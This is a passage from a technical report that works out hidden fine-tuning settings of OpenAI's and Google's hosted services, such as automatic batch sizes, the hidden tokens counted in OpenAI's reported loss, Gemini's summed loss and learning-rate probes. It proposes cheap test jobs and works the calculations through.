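| About 6,000 examples, 2 epochs | 12 | 8 | About 8 |
| 7,216 examples, 1 epoch | 14 | 4 | 4 |

The two rules agree at three epochs because $3n/1500$ is 0.2% of $n$. A researcher who always trained for three epochs would see no difference between them.

This is still a guess, fitted to three jobs after the fact. If we take the approximate figures as exact, any target from 1,444 to 1,500 steps would fit equally well, but 1,500 also appears in two user reports. A user in *Why is the default batch size set to 1 for fine-tuning* reports 1,500 steps in some huge jobs, and about one step per example in jobs where examples times epochs came to less than 1,000. The forum user who expected 12,000 lines in a results file found 1,500 lines. A limit on the length of results files could explain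 both reports, but not the batch sizes.

*Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* describes the automatic batch size as consistently 1, which fits the formula less well. One of its GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs had 300 examples and 10 epochs, for which the formula gives 2, but only just. A target slightly above 1,500 steps would give 1 for that job and still give 7 or 8 for the file of about 6,000 examples. A batch size of 1 would be harder to explain for the larger jobs, which had 15,000 examples, because the formula gives 10 for a single epoch and the old rule gives 30. But the paper's statement is in a passage about the small jobs for individual projects, so it may not cover the large ones. The large jobs' records would show whether it does.

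If the formula is right, adding epochs to a large job doesn't add steps when the batch size is on "auto". For example, 6,000 examples would take 1,500 steps whether the job ran for one epoch with batches of 4 or two epochs with batches of 8. A customer who follows OpenAI's advice to add an epoch or two when a model has learned too little may therefore get less extra training than expected, unless they also hold the batch size constant.

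### Testing the rule with different dataset sizes

Customers who still have access to OpenAI's service could test the formula with a few cheap probe jobs. The following design is untested.

The quickest comparison uses a single file of 2,000 short examples. The customer submits it four times, with the batch size on "auto" and a different number of epochs each time:

| Epochs | 0.2% rule | 1,500-step formula |
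|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |

At 25 tokens per example, the four jobs would train on 600,000 tokens in total. If the resolved batch size appears as soon as training starts, the customer could read it and cancel the job.

The next step is to vary the dataset size while keeping the same kind of examples and always training for one epoch. If the epochs were left on "auto", the service might change them along with the batch size, which would confound the test. Under the formula, the batch size should jump from 1 to 2 at 3,000 examples and from 2 to 3 at 4,500. Under the old rule, it should rise by one for every 500 examples. The customer can locate a jump by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Eight jobs would narrow an interval of 2,000 examples to fewer than 10.

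The service might also base the batch size on the number of tokens instead of the number of examples. The customer could test this by doubling the length of every example, keeping the number of examples fixed, and checking whether the batch size changes. Running the smallest and largest files on a second model would show whether both models follow the same rule. These jobs would also return multipliers, which might explain the odd value of 1.8.

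The number of steps should equal examples times epochs divided by the resolved batch size. For 6,000 examples and two epochs, a batch size of 8 gives 1,500 steps and one of 12 gives 1,000. The step number of the final checkpoint shows which is right. If the file doesn't divide evenly into batches, the step count also shows whether the service drops leftover examples. One epoch of 4,600 examples in batches of 3 takes 1,533 steps if the service drops the leftover example and 1,534 if it trains on it. A much lower step count than expected would suggest that the service packs several examples into one sequence.

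### What the records leave out

Even a complete set of records would not contain the base learning rate, the schedule, the optimizer or the type of fine-tuning. Researchers fill these gaps with conflicting assumptions. Costa and Vicente describe their OpenAI jobs as full-weight fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) assumes that OpenAI uses LoRA, and adds that the official documentation didn't explain the multiplier. Both studies used models from the GPT-4.1 family, and neither had a record showing which type of fine-tuning OpenAI applied.

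A recorded multiplier may differ from the one the service applied. In the forum thread *Inconsistent Fine-Tuning Results*, a user trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the same 50 to 100 examples for two epochs, with a batch size of 1 and a multiplier of 0.0001. GPT-4o began to add nonsense to its output, while GPT-4o mini barely changed. With a base rate of 1e-4, even 200 steps at that multiplier could move a weight by at most about 0.000002 (calculated here), which is very unlikely to make a model produce nonsense. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* gives 0.1 to 10 as the range for manual multipliers, so the service may have raised the user's value to some minimum. The two models could also have different base rates, which might explain why they responded differently.

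Many papers don't report the values the service chose for automatic settings. For GPT-4.1, *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports one epoch and "automatically selected hyperparameters". Later researchers may be unable to recover these values. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) could not include the original study's GPT-4.x models because the fine-tuning service was no longer available.

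For every job, researchers should save the request, the finished record, the full dated name of the model, the submission date, the number of examples and the final step number. The defaults have varied between jobs on the same model, so a value from another paper is not a reliable substitute for the job's own record. Repeating the *Story Imprinting* job on another service with batches of 14, as the old rule suggests, would take about 515 steps instead of 1,804. At the same learning rate, each weight could move less than a third as far.

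## Training on data whose final loss is known in advance

A customer can't check how the service calculates the reported loss on ordinary training data, because nobody knows what the loss should be. Even a perfectly trained model can't predict every word of a real answer, and its remaining error depends on how predictable the text is. If the answers are instead random draws from a short list, the customer can calculate the lowest possible loss in advance. If the model has learned the list and the reported loss still settles at a different value, the service must be calculating something other than the plain average.

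Researchers ran this test on GPT-4.1 after OpenAI's service reported unexpected loss and accuracy in another of their projects. They concluded that the service counts two tokens per answer that the customer never sees. For one-word answers, this cuts the reported loss to a third of the average over visible tokens and raises the reported accuracy of guessing between two equally likely answers from 50% to 83%.

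### Why the final loss is predictable

Suppose half the answers in a training file are BLUE and half are GREEN, and the colour can't be predicted from the prompt. The best a model can do is give each colour a probability of 0.5. The loss on the colour token is then −ln 0.5, or 0.693, whichever colour appears. With $k$ equally common colours, it is $\ln k$.

More generally, let $q_c$ be the share of answers that are colour $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that the model gives that colour. The average loss splits into two parts:

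$$-\sum_c q_c \ln p_c = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c + \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the answers, which depends only on the file. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true shares. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce only the second term, so the average loss on the colour token can't settle below the entropy. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) uses the same split to train models to vary their answers.

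The model doesn't have to match the shares exactly for the test to work. If it gives BLUE 0.55 and GREEN 0.45, its average loss is 0.698 instead of 0.693 (calculated here). A badly overconfident model would be easy to spot, since probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.204.

The method assumes that a model can learn proportions from examples that each show a single answer. Language models are usually poor at producing random answers in requested proportions, but training can improve this. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 open-weight models to draw random numbers from distributions described in the prompt. In one version, each training answer was a single random draw, and the loss was ordinary cross-entropy. In the other, the training signal contained the full set of probabilities. Both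 versions brought the models' samples much closer to the target, typically cutting the error by a factor of two to four, even for kinds of distribution absent from the training data. With the same number of updates, the two versions performed about equally well. Learning one fixed list of two to six colours should be considerably easier.

If the prompts all differ, a model that trains for several epochs could memorize which prompt goes with which colour, and its loss would fall below $\ln k$. Using the same prompt throughout prevents this.

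### The four colour datasets

The researchers made four datasets of about 6,000 conversations, in which the assistant's answer was always a single colour word. The first dataset used BLUE and GREEN. The others added RED, then BLACK and WHITE, then GRAY, for totals of three, five and six colours. The colours were equally common in each dataset. Each word is a single token for GPT-4.1, so the visible answer was always one token long.

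They trained GPT-4.1 on each dataset for two epochs, which was enough for the loss to level off. They used the default batch size and learning-rate multiplier, and a single conversation as validation data.

Suppose the service also counts $m$ hidden tokens per answer, and that the model predicts them with near certainty. They add almost nothing to the total loss, but they increase the number of tokens it is divided by. Accuracy goes up, because the hidden tokens are nearly always right. The expected values are:

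$$\text{loss} = \frac{\ln k}{1+m} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{m + 1/k}{1+m}$$

The $1/k$ is the chance that the model's top guess is the right colour. A wrong guess doesn't affect the hidden tokens, because the service gives the model the correct preceding tokens before each prediction.

With $m = 2$, the loss is $(\ln k)/3$ and the accuracy is $(2 + 1/k)/3$. The table compares these values with two simpler possibilities (calculated here):

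| Colours | Loss with no hidden tokens | Loss with one | Loss with two | Accuracy with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.231 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1.099 | 0.549 | 0.366 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 1.609 | 0.805 | 0.536 | 0.733 |
| 6 | 1.792 | 0.896 | 0.597 | 0.722 |

The researchers plotted the loss and accuracy curves from OpenAI's dashboard and concluded that all four datasets matched the predictions for two hidden tokens. The predictions differ greatly depending on the number of hidden tokens. With two colours, for example, the loss would be 50% higher with one hidden token than with two.

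The validation conversation gives a simpler check. It has only one visible token, so when the model guesses the colour wrong, the accuracy is $m/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of hidden tokens. That would be 0 with none, 0.5 with one and 0.75 with three. The researchers observed 0.67, which fits two.

Using four datasets instead of one also helps rule out other explanations. If the hidden tokens were hard to predict, they would raise all four losses by the same amount. A loss of 0.1 on each hidden token would add 0.067 to every value in the "Loss with two" column (calculated here). If the service instead divided its loss by three before reporting it, the loss curves would look the same without any hidden tokens. The accuracy for two colours would then be 0.5, or 0.167 if the service divided that by three as well, and neither value is close to 0.833.

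### What the hidden tokens might be

The researchers think that one of the tokens marks the end of the answer and the other is some other special token. Neither guess is confirmed, and the tokens don't have to come after the visible answer. The second token in OpenAI's count is the unusual one. Counting one end marker is normal, because a model has to learn when to stop, and the loss formula that Baldelli and colleagues published for their own training averages over the answer and one end token.

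In its guide, OpenAI promises customers statistics on their training and test files during a job but doesn't define them. In Microsoft's worked example for its own service, three answers of two tokens each, with five of the six tokens predicted correctly, have an accuracy of 0.83. If each answer also had two hidden tokens, all predicted correctly, the accuracy would be 11 out of 12, or 0.92 (calculated here). Microsoft may have simplified its example, or its service may calculate accuracy differently from OpenAI's. Training the two-colour file on Azure would settle this, but that is untested.

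The hidden tokens probably make little difference to the training itself, but they affect how customers should interpret the reported loss. If every answer in a file has the same length, the hidden tokens divide the gradient from the visible tokens by a constant, which AdamW cancels.

### Why a coin flip looks 83% accurate

Many customers fine-tune models to give one-word verdicts, such as True or False. If the labels in the file are random, or follow a rule too hard for the model to learn, the model learns only to answer with one of the two words. The customer would expect an accuracy of about 50% but see 83%, and might naturally conclude that the model had learned most of the task.

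The mistake is especially harmful in research on whether training changes a model's behaviour. A team might train a model on a true-or-false rule, see 83%, and assume that the training worked. If the model then failed to apply the rule elsewhere, the team would report that the knowledge didn't transfer, when in fact the model had never learned the rule. A more suspicious team might spend days looking for a leak in its data that would make random labels predictable.

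For one-token answers, the correction is simple. If the reported accuracy is $r$, the accuracy on the visible token is $3r - 2$, assuming that the model always gets the hidden tokens right:

| Reported accuracy | Accuracy on the visible token (calculated here) |
|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0% |
| 0.83 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 85% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

Uneven labels inflate the reported accuracy further. If 70% of the answers are False, a model that always answers False scores 0.90.

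According to a reply in *Loss Function in Fine Tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, OpenAI's older service reported "sequence accuracy" on validation data, which was the percentage of correct completions rather than correct tokens. This would have made the problem obvious, because a classifier no better than a coin flip would score about 50%. Customers of the current service can measure the same thing by asking the finished model a few hundred held-out questions and counting the correct answers.

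### Longer answers

The correction shrinks as answers get longer. If an answer has $T$ visible tokens and the service adds two more that the model predicts perfectly, the loss per visible token is the reported loss times $(T+2)/T$. This factor is 3 for one visible token, 1.2 for ten and 1.02 for a hundred.

One customer trained GPT-4o mini on 130 examples and couldn't tell whether a validation loss of 0.5317 was good. If the loss is a plain average over tokens, the model gave the correct tokens a typical probability (geometric mean) of 0.59. If that average includes two hidden tokens per answer, the typical probability for the visible tokens would be only 0.20 for single-word answers, but 0.58 for answers of a hundred tokens (calculated here).

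The researchers did not test longer answers, so these corrections assume that the service always adds exactly two tokens. When answers differ in length, the loss also depends on how the service averages it. The service could average over all the tokens in a batch, which would give long answers more influence, or average within each answer first, which would give every answer the same influence. The two methods give the same result when all the answers are one word.

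A file with two kinds of answer could show whether the service averages the loss over all tokens pooled together or within each answer first, although nobody appears to have tried this. Half the conversations would end in BLUE or GREEN at random, and the other half would have a different prompt and always end in the same ten-token sentence. Once the model has learned the sentence, only the colours contribute to the loss. With batches of 8, the reported loss would average about 0.05 with pooling and 0.116 with averaging within each answer (calculated here). The result would apply only to the reported loss, because OpenAI might train on a differently weighted one.

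### Finding the batch size from the jitter

The colour data can also reveal how many examples were in each batch. Training accuracy is calculated separately for each batch, so it depends on how many of the model's guesses happen to be right. With batch size $B$ and $c$ correct colours, the reported accuracy is:

$$\frac{2B + c}{3B} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{c}{3B}$$

One more correct colour raises the accuracy by $1/(3B)$. For a batch of 8, that is 0.042, and the only possible values are 0.667, 0.708, 0.750 and so on up to 1. The researchers attributed the jitter in their accuracy curves to a batch size of about 8. If the chance of guessing a colour correctly is $p = 1/k$, the standard deviation of the accuracy from batch to batch is:

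$$\frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}$$

For two colours, this gives the following values, all calculated here:

| Batch size | Gap between neighbouring values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.059 |
| 12 | 0.028 | 0.048 |

The gap gives the batch size exactly if the results file has enough decimal places. If the customer only has a plot, the standard deviation still gives a good estimate. Over the last 750 steps of a job, the estimate would be 8 with an uncertainty of about 0.4, which rules out the 12 that OpenAI's old 0.2% rule would give. The customer should leave out the early steps, when the model is still learning the colours, and turn off any smoothing on the plot.

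The loss curve should be much steadier than the accuracy curve. When the model gives both colours a probability of 0.5, every answer has the same loss, so the mix of colours in a batch doesn't affect the loss. If the model leans towards one colour at 0.55 to 0.45, the reported loss varies with a standard deviation of about 0.012 for batches of 8 (calculated here). Larger swings late in the job would mean that the model's probabilities are still noticeably uneven.

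OpenAI reports the batch size in the job record, so its customers would mainly use this method to check the record. It could also settle whether the user's 1,500-line file in *Fine Tune GPT-3.5 Results File* came from batches of 8 or from smaller batches with some steps left out. For a colour job of the same size (4,000 examples, three epochs) with two hidden tokens, the accuracy values would be 0.042 apart if the batch size was 8 and 0.333 apart if it was 1. A gap of 0.042 would also support the guess that automatic batch sizes aim for about 1,500 steps. This use of the gaps is untested.

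The same user asked whether the service shuffles the examples before each epoch, and nobody in the thread answered. A sorted file would show whether it shuffles at all. If all 3,000 BLUE answers come first and the service keeps the order, the model trains only on BLUE answers for the first 375 steps of 8 examples each. The loss falls almost to zero, then jumps when the GREEN answers begin. If the service shuffles the file, the loss settles near 0.231.

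To find out whether the order of examples changes between epochs, the customer could make BLUE the answer in 60% of them. Once the model has learned this, it always predicts BLUE, and the accuracy depends only on how many BLUE answers are in the batch. If the order stays the same, the second epoch's accuracy values will match the first's line by line. If the order changes, only about one line in five would match (calculated here). Both designs are untested, but each needs only one cheap job.

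### Other models and the learning rate

Only the GPT-4.1 result is based on all four datasets. The researchers' preliminary experiments suggested that GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano behave the same way. Nano is being retired first, so its result will probably stay preliminary, but customers who still have access to the other two models can repeat the test on them.

The two-token correction needs testing before it is used on other companies' models. Google's Gemini, for example, may include the prompt in its reported loss, according to *Fun-tuning* (2025).

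The final loss is also very weak evidence about the learning rate. Jobs with base learning rates of 1e-5 and 1e-4 would both end near 0.231 on the two-colour file if both had enough steps to learn the proportions and neither was unstable. The GPT-4.1 jobs therefore show only that the default rate was high enough to learn a list of colours in about 1,500 steps and low enough that training didn't fail.

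## Reading the loss of a nearly unchanged model

The colour test works only after the model has learned its data. A customer can also study the reported loss without the effects of training by setting the learning rate close to zero. A training program normally calculates the loss on a batch before using that batch to update the weights, so the first loss of any job is measured on the model that the company already sells. With a learning rate close to zero, the weights barely move after that, so every later loss is measured on nearly the same model.

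In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets and colleagues used this method on the Gemini API, a Google developer service that was separate from Google Cloud's. They wanted to exploit the reported losses in a security attack, but their preliminary measurements also show what those losses mean. At the time, customers could set the number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, and the service returned a loss for every step.

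### Keeping the weights still

A tiny learning-rate setting doesn't guarantee tiny updates, because some services multiply the setting by a hidden base rate. The team therefore fine-tuned on the same file at many settings between about 1e-45 and 1e-13, and the losses were identical to the last reported digit. A hidden base rate would multiply every setting by the same factor, so the actual rates would still span 32 orders of magnitude. If the updates at the highest rates had affected the loss, those losses would have differed from the ones at the lowest rates.

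Google's documentation was less worrying than OpenAI's. Google's *Resource*, a technical reference for the Gemini API, lists the learning rate and the multiplier as alternative fields and gives a default rate of 0.001 or 0.0002, depending on the number of examples. The experiment would have worked even if that page were wrong.

The result also makes sense numerically. If Google used AdamW, 1,000 steps at a rate of 1e-13 could move a weight by at most about 1e-10, ignoring weight decay, by this report's calculation. In the common 32-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 1e-9 apart, so rounding would erase each update to a weight of that size. The service rejected rates below roughly 1e-45, which is close to the smallest positive number in that format, about 1.4e-45. The lower limit was therefore probably a side effect of the software, and Google may never have chosen a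 minimum rate.

The losses could also be identical because the service raised every very low learning rate to some minimum without reporting it. All the jobs would then have run at the same rate and returned the same losses, even though the weights were moving. The team's next experiment makes this unlikely.

### Six losses in the wrong order

The team made a six-line file from three examples. The first example appeared once, the second twice and the third three times. They trained for one epoch with a batch size of 1, so the service returned one loss per line, and used a tiny learning rate so that the model barely changed. One loss value appeared once, another twice and another three times.

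Copies of the same example therefore had the same loss, wherever they appeared in the job. If the weights had been changing, a later copy would normally have had a lower loss, because the model had already trained on an earlier one.

The losses came back in a different order from the file, which showed that the service shuffled the examples. The team didn't know the loss of any example in advance, so they could detect this only by counting repeated values. Files of other sizes gave the same result. A spike at step 40 of a Gemini loss curve therefore may not come from line 40 of the file.

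The matching losses also suggest that Google used neither dropout in the main network nor weight decay in its original form, although the paper does not draw these conclusions. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, so copies of the same example would have had slightly different losses. The original form of weight decay would have kept shrinking every trained weight even at a learning rate of 1e-45.

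If Google trained all the weights, the experiment rules out both dropout and weight decay. It rules out much less if Google used LoRA, because a new adapter adds nothing to the model's output and a tiny learning rate barely changes that, so dropout or weight decay inside the adapter would have no visible effect.

### A sum instead of an average

Google did not document how it calculated the loss. It could have used cross-entropy over the answer, cross-entropy over the prompt and answer, or some formula of its own. To find out, the team needed the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. The Gemini API didn't provide them, but Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses, returned the average log-probability per token of the answers it generated.

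The team started with three prompts, including a request for an essay on exercise and a question about elves and fairies. They cut the model's answer to each prompt at increasing lengths and compared the reported loss with the average multiplied by the number of tokens. Both grew with length. For any one prompt the difference between them stayed nearly constant, but it varied from prompt to prompt. This suggested the formula

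$$\text{reported loss} = K(x) - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $l$ is its length in tokens, and $K(x)$ is an unexplained amount that depends on the prompt. An ordinary average would divide the sum by $l$, and Google's service apparently didn't.

The second test used ten open-ended questions. The team cut the answers to the same length, fitted a straight line relating the average log-probabilities to the reported losses, and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation in the losses that the line explains. They repeated this for longer and longer answers. $R^2$ approached 1, as the formula predicts, because differences in $K(x)$ stay the same size while differences between the sums grow.

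A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose $K(x)$ has a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, the average loss per token has one of 0.1, and the two are unrelated:

| Answer length in tokens | Standard deviation of the sums | Expected $R^2$ (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.94 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.99 |

The ten-question test can't distinguish a sum from an average, however. When all answers have the same length, dividing every loss by that length leaves $R^2$ unchanged. The evidence for a sum comes from the first test, in which the loss grew with answer length, but that test covered only three prompts. The slope of the fitted line would have helped, because under the formula it should equal the number of tokens, but the team recorded only the quality of the fit.

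Both tests also used answers the model had written itself, so it assigned them high probability. Training files often contain answers the model would not have written. The formula probably holds for those too, since cross-entropy treats all tokens alike, but the tests could have missed an unusual rule for very unlikely tokens.

### Why one user saw a loss of 229

A summed loss explains values that otherwise look wrong. In the Google forum thread *Fine-tuning gemini-1.5-flash*, Al_Shayda reported that the loss fell from 229 to 65 over five epochs of training on 350 question-and-answer pairs, with a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 4. Al_Shayda asked what these "points" were, and someone replied only that they were values of the loss function.

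Both losses are ordinary as sums over tokens, but they can't be averages per token. A model that gave equal probability to 250,000 possible tokens would have an average loss of only 12.4, and an average of 229 would mean a typical probability of about 1 in $10^{99}$ for each correct token. If the answers were 150 tokens long and $K(x)$ was small, the loss per token fell from 1.53 to 0.43 (all calculated here; the post doesn't give the length of the answers).

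Google's reference defines the reported figure as the mean loss of the training examples in a step, without mentioning tokens. This fits a service that sums the loss over each answer and averages those sums across the batch. Such a service should report much smaller losses for very short answers. Google published a 2023 example in which an older model from its PaLM family learned to give the next number in a sequence, starting with a loss of about 7.28. That is consistent with a sum over a few tokens, but an untrained model could also have a per-token average that high.

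A customer who didn't know that the loss is summed over tokens could easily misjudge a job. If two files are equally hard per token but one has answers three times as long, the file with longer answers will have about three times the loss. The two extra tokens per answer in OpenAI's reported loss make short answers look easier than they are.

Al_Shayda then started a second job from the fine-tuned model, and the loss again fell from about 225 to 65. The forum reply suggested that harder data could explain the high starting loss. But the two curves were so similar that the second job probably used the same file, in which case its first loss should have been near 65. The second job more likely started from the original model again. Running a job on the fine-tuned model with a near-zero learning rate would have settled this, since every loss would have been near 65 if the service had loaded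 the right weights.

### The unexplained constant

Labunets and colleagues did not work out what $K(x)$ contains. They suggested that the service might include the prompt's tokens in the loss as well as the answer's, and might add other terms or tokens that customers can't see. If the prompt is included, $K(x)$ is roughly the loss on the prompt. A 10-token question with an average loss of 3 per token would add 30.

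A few fixed marker tokens that the model always predicts equally well can't be the whole explanation, because they would add the same amount to the loss for every prompt. A marker at the end of the answer could add a varying amount. The team cut the answers short, presumably often in mid-sentence, where the model would give an end marker a very low probability. If that probability were one in a million, the marker alone would add 13.8 to the loss (calculated here). But the amount would vary with where the answer was cut, so the end marker explains a nearly constant difference less well than the prompt does.

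The customer could have distinguished between these explanations by comparing the losses on two prompts of equal length, one a well-known proverb and the other random words, each followed by the same short answer. If the service included prompt tokens in the loss, the random words would have produced a much higher loss. Nobody appears to have run this test, which would also require using Vertex AI's figures to subtract the effect of a small change in the answer's own probability.

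If $K(x)$ is the loss on the prompt, it stays constant only while the model is unchanged, which matters to anyone who trains at a normal rate. Part of Al_Shayda's drop in loss from 229 to 65 could then come from the model learning to predict the questions, and the customer couldn't tell from the total loss how well the model had learned the answers. Even so, Google may not have trained on the prompts, since a service can report one loss and minimize another.

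### Two services, one assumed model

The comparison depends on the Gemini API and Vertex AI having run the same model, which the team assumed. The high $R^2$ doesn't prove this, because the losses of two slightly different models would tend to be high or low on the same answers. The nearly constant difference for each prompt is better evidence. If one model's loss had been higher by 0.02 per token, the gap would have grown by 10 over 500 tokens, by this report's calculation.

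Google's *Fine-tuning tutorial* calls the base model "gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning", so the tunable version had a different name from the ordinary one. The two may have had the same weights or slightly different ones. A small mismatch would make $K(x)$ less certain but would hardly make an average look like a sum.

Researchers can no longer check this on the same models. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025, the Gemini API has had no tunable model since Google deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025. A reply in the forum thread *Persistent 404 "Publisher Model not found" error for gemini-1.5-flash in Vertex AI* says that Vertex AI stopped supporting Gemini 1.5 and all earlier versions by late 2025. The formula is therefore good evidence about one service around 2024, but only a hypothesis about Google's current service.

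### Google's limits of April 2025

Labunets and colleagues reported the security problem to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate high enough that fine-tuning could no longer leave a model nearly unchanged. It also set a minimum batch size of 4 so that customers could no longer match losses to individual examples. Google did not give the minimum learning rate in its statement.

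These limits also block legitimate measurements. The weights now change between steps, so a difference between two losses could come from the examples or from the training in between. The experiment with six lines needs one loss per line, but the service reports only an average for each batch of four. Customers also lose a simple way to find bad data, because a wrong answer that adds 40 to its own loss adds only 10 to the batch average.

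Researchers who study how fine-tuning changes behaviour also lose a useful control. A job with a near-zero learning rate sends the data through the whole service and returns a model with almost the same weights as the original. If that model behaves differently from the provider's original model, the cause must be something other than training, such as different software for running customers' models.

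The new minimum affected ordinary customers less, since the default batch size was already 4 or 16. But Google's tutorial trains on 15 examples with a batch size of 2, which is no longer allowed. With batches of 4, the same job makes about half as many updates. *Fun-tuning* warned that restricting these settings would make the service less useful to well-meaning developers.

Google's remaining service, on Google Cloud, lets customers scale the learning rate but not set it. It does report more detailed measurements, which for Gemini 2.0 Flash include a "total loss" and the number of predicted tokens at each step.

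A customer could use the token count to work out which tokens the service includes in its loss, without needing a tiny learning rate. This method is untested, and it assumes that the service reports every step and that the token count and the loss cover the same tokens. The customer would train for one epoch on 1,000 one-token answers and add up the counts. A total of 1,000 would mean that the service counts only the visible answers, and 2,000 would mean that it counts one extra token per answer. The customer would then add 20 tokens to every prompt and run the job again. If the total rose by 20,000, the service would be counting the prompts too.

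## Inferring learning rate and schedule from the shape of loss curves

At a near-zero learning rate, the reported loss measures the original model. At a normal rate, it also reflects how far each step moves the weights, so the shape of the curve depends on the rate and its schedule. A customer can use the curve to check whether doubling the learning-rate multiplier doubles the learning rate, and whether the rate rises or falls during a job. The absolute rate is much harder to infer because it requires a comparison with another model.

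No one appears to have published an estimate of a closed service's absolute learning rate from its loss curves, or a set of curves from one hosted model at several learning rate multipliers. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* tried six multipliers on GPT-3, but only to find the best one. The probe jobs proposed in this section are therefore untested, and their predicted curves are calculations.

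### The first update

After one batch, Adam's corrected averages are just the gradient and its square. The first update to weight $j$ is therefore

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta_1\,\frac{g_j}{|g_j|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta_1\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$$

Every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate, however steep or shallow its gradient. For a small step, the change in the loss is the sum over all weights of the gradient times the movement:

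$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j g_j\,\Delta w_j \approx -\eta_1 \sum_j |g_j| = -\,b\,k\,s_1\,G$$

Here $G$ is the sum of the absolute gradients of all the trained weights. Suppose a job trains 10 billion weights with an average absolute gradient of 1e-7. Then $G$ is 1,000, and at a rate of 1e-5 the loss falls by 0.01. A job with a $G$ of 100 and a rate of 1e-4 would have the same fall. The customer knows the multiplier $k$ but can't see $G$, so they can't work out the base rate $b$ from the first step.

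To measure how much an update lowers the loss, the customer needs the loss on the same data before and after the update. In an ordinary job, the second loss comes from a different batch, which may be easier or harder, and this can change the loss by far more than 0.01. A file containing many copies of one example avoids this because every batch is the same. If the first two losses are exactly equal, the first update probably had a learning rate of zero, as it does in warmups that start from zero.

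With LoRA, the initial slope of the loss curve depends on even more hidden settings. Thinking Machines showed that it depends on the product of $\alpha$, the starting scale of $A$, and the learning rate of $B$, so doubling $\alpha$ and halving the learning rate of $B$ leaves the slope unchanged.

### Testing whether the multiplier is linear

OpenAI describes its multiplier as a scaling factor for the learning rate. Google was more explicit about its older Gemini API, defining the actual rate as the multiplier times a default that depends on the model and dataset size. Either service could still have rounded the customer's value or raised very low values to a minimum.

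Two jobs on the same file can test this. The base rate, the schedule and $G$ are the same in both, so they cancel when the customer divides one first-step fall $D$ by the other:

$$\frac{D(k_2)}{D(k_1)} \approx \frac{k_2}{k_1}$$

A constant correction to the reported loss, such as the one for hidden tokens, cancels too. Larger steps reduce the loss slightly less than predicted because the loss surface curves, which adds a term proportional to the square of the rate. The table assumes the loss falls by $0.01k - 0.0002k^2$ for a linear multiplier and shows two ways a service might depart from this.

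| Multiplier | Linear | Values below 1 raised to 1 | Rate follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0098 | 0.0070 |
| 1 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| 2 | 0.0192 | 0.0192 | 0.0137 |
| 4 | 0.0368 | 0.0368 | 0.0192 |

The first loss should be the same in all the jobs, since no update has happened yet. The customer can use any difference to roughly estimate the service's numerical noise.

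In *Inconsistent Fine-Tuning Results*, GPT-4o produced nonsense at a multiplier of 0.0001, which could be due to either a hidden minimum learning rate or the JSON output mode. Another customer later got rid of similar nonsense by switching that mode off when querying the model, and the original user came to suspect it too. A fall in loss at the first step would have been better evidence of a minimum. If a multiplier of 1 lowers the loss by 0.0098 at that step, a multiplier of 0.0001 should lower it by only about 0.000001 under linear scaling, so any visible fall would point to a minimum.

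### Rescaled losses, epsilon and clipping

A company may train on a loss that is larger or smaller than the one it reports. If it multiplies the loss by $c$, Adam's update becomes

$$\eta_t\,\frac{c\,\hat m_t}{c\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} = \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon/c}$$

The only effect is to divide $\epsilon$ by $c$. With the value of 1e-8 that Kingma and Ba recommend, this makes no practical difference to a weight with a large gradient but a big difference to one with a tiny gradient:

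| Absolute gradient | Share of the full first step (calculated here) |
|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 99% |
| 1e-7 | 91% |
| 1e-8 | 50% |
| 1e-9 | 9% |

Large models can fall in the lower half of this table. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that typical gradients shrink as models grow, and were close to 1e-8 at the largest size and learning rate tested. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 1e-15 improved the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported the same problem in a different kind of network, where averaging over the batch had made the gradients very small. Summing the loss over 200 answer tokens instead of averaging it makes the gradients 200 times as large, so $\epsilon$ matters much less for a service that sums.

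The linearity test still works when $\epsilon$ matters. The first gradient is the same at every multiplier, so $\epsilon$ reduces every first-step drop in loss by the same fraction.

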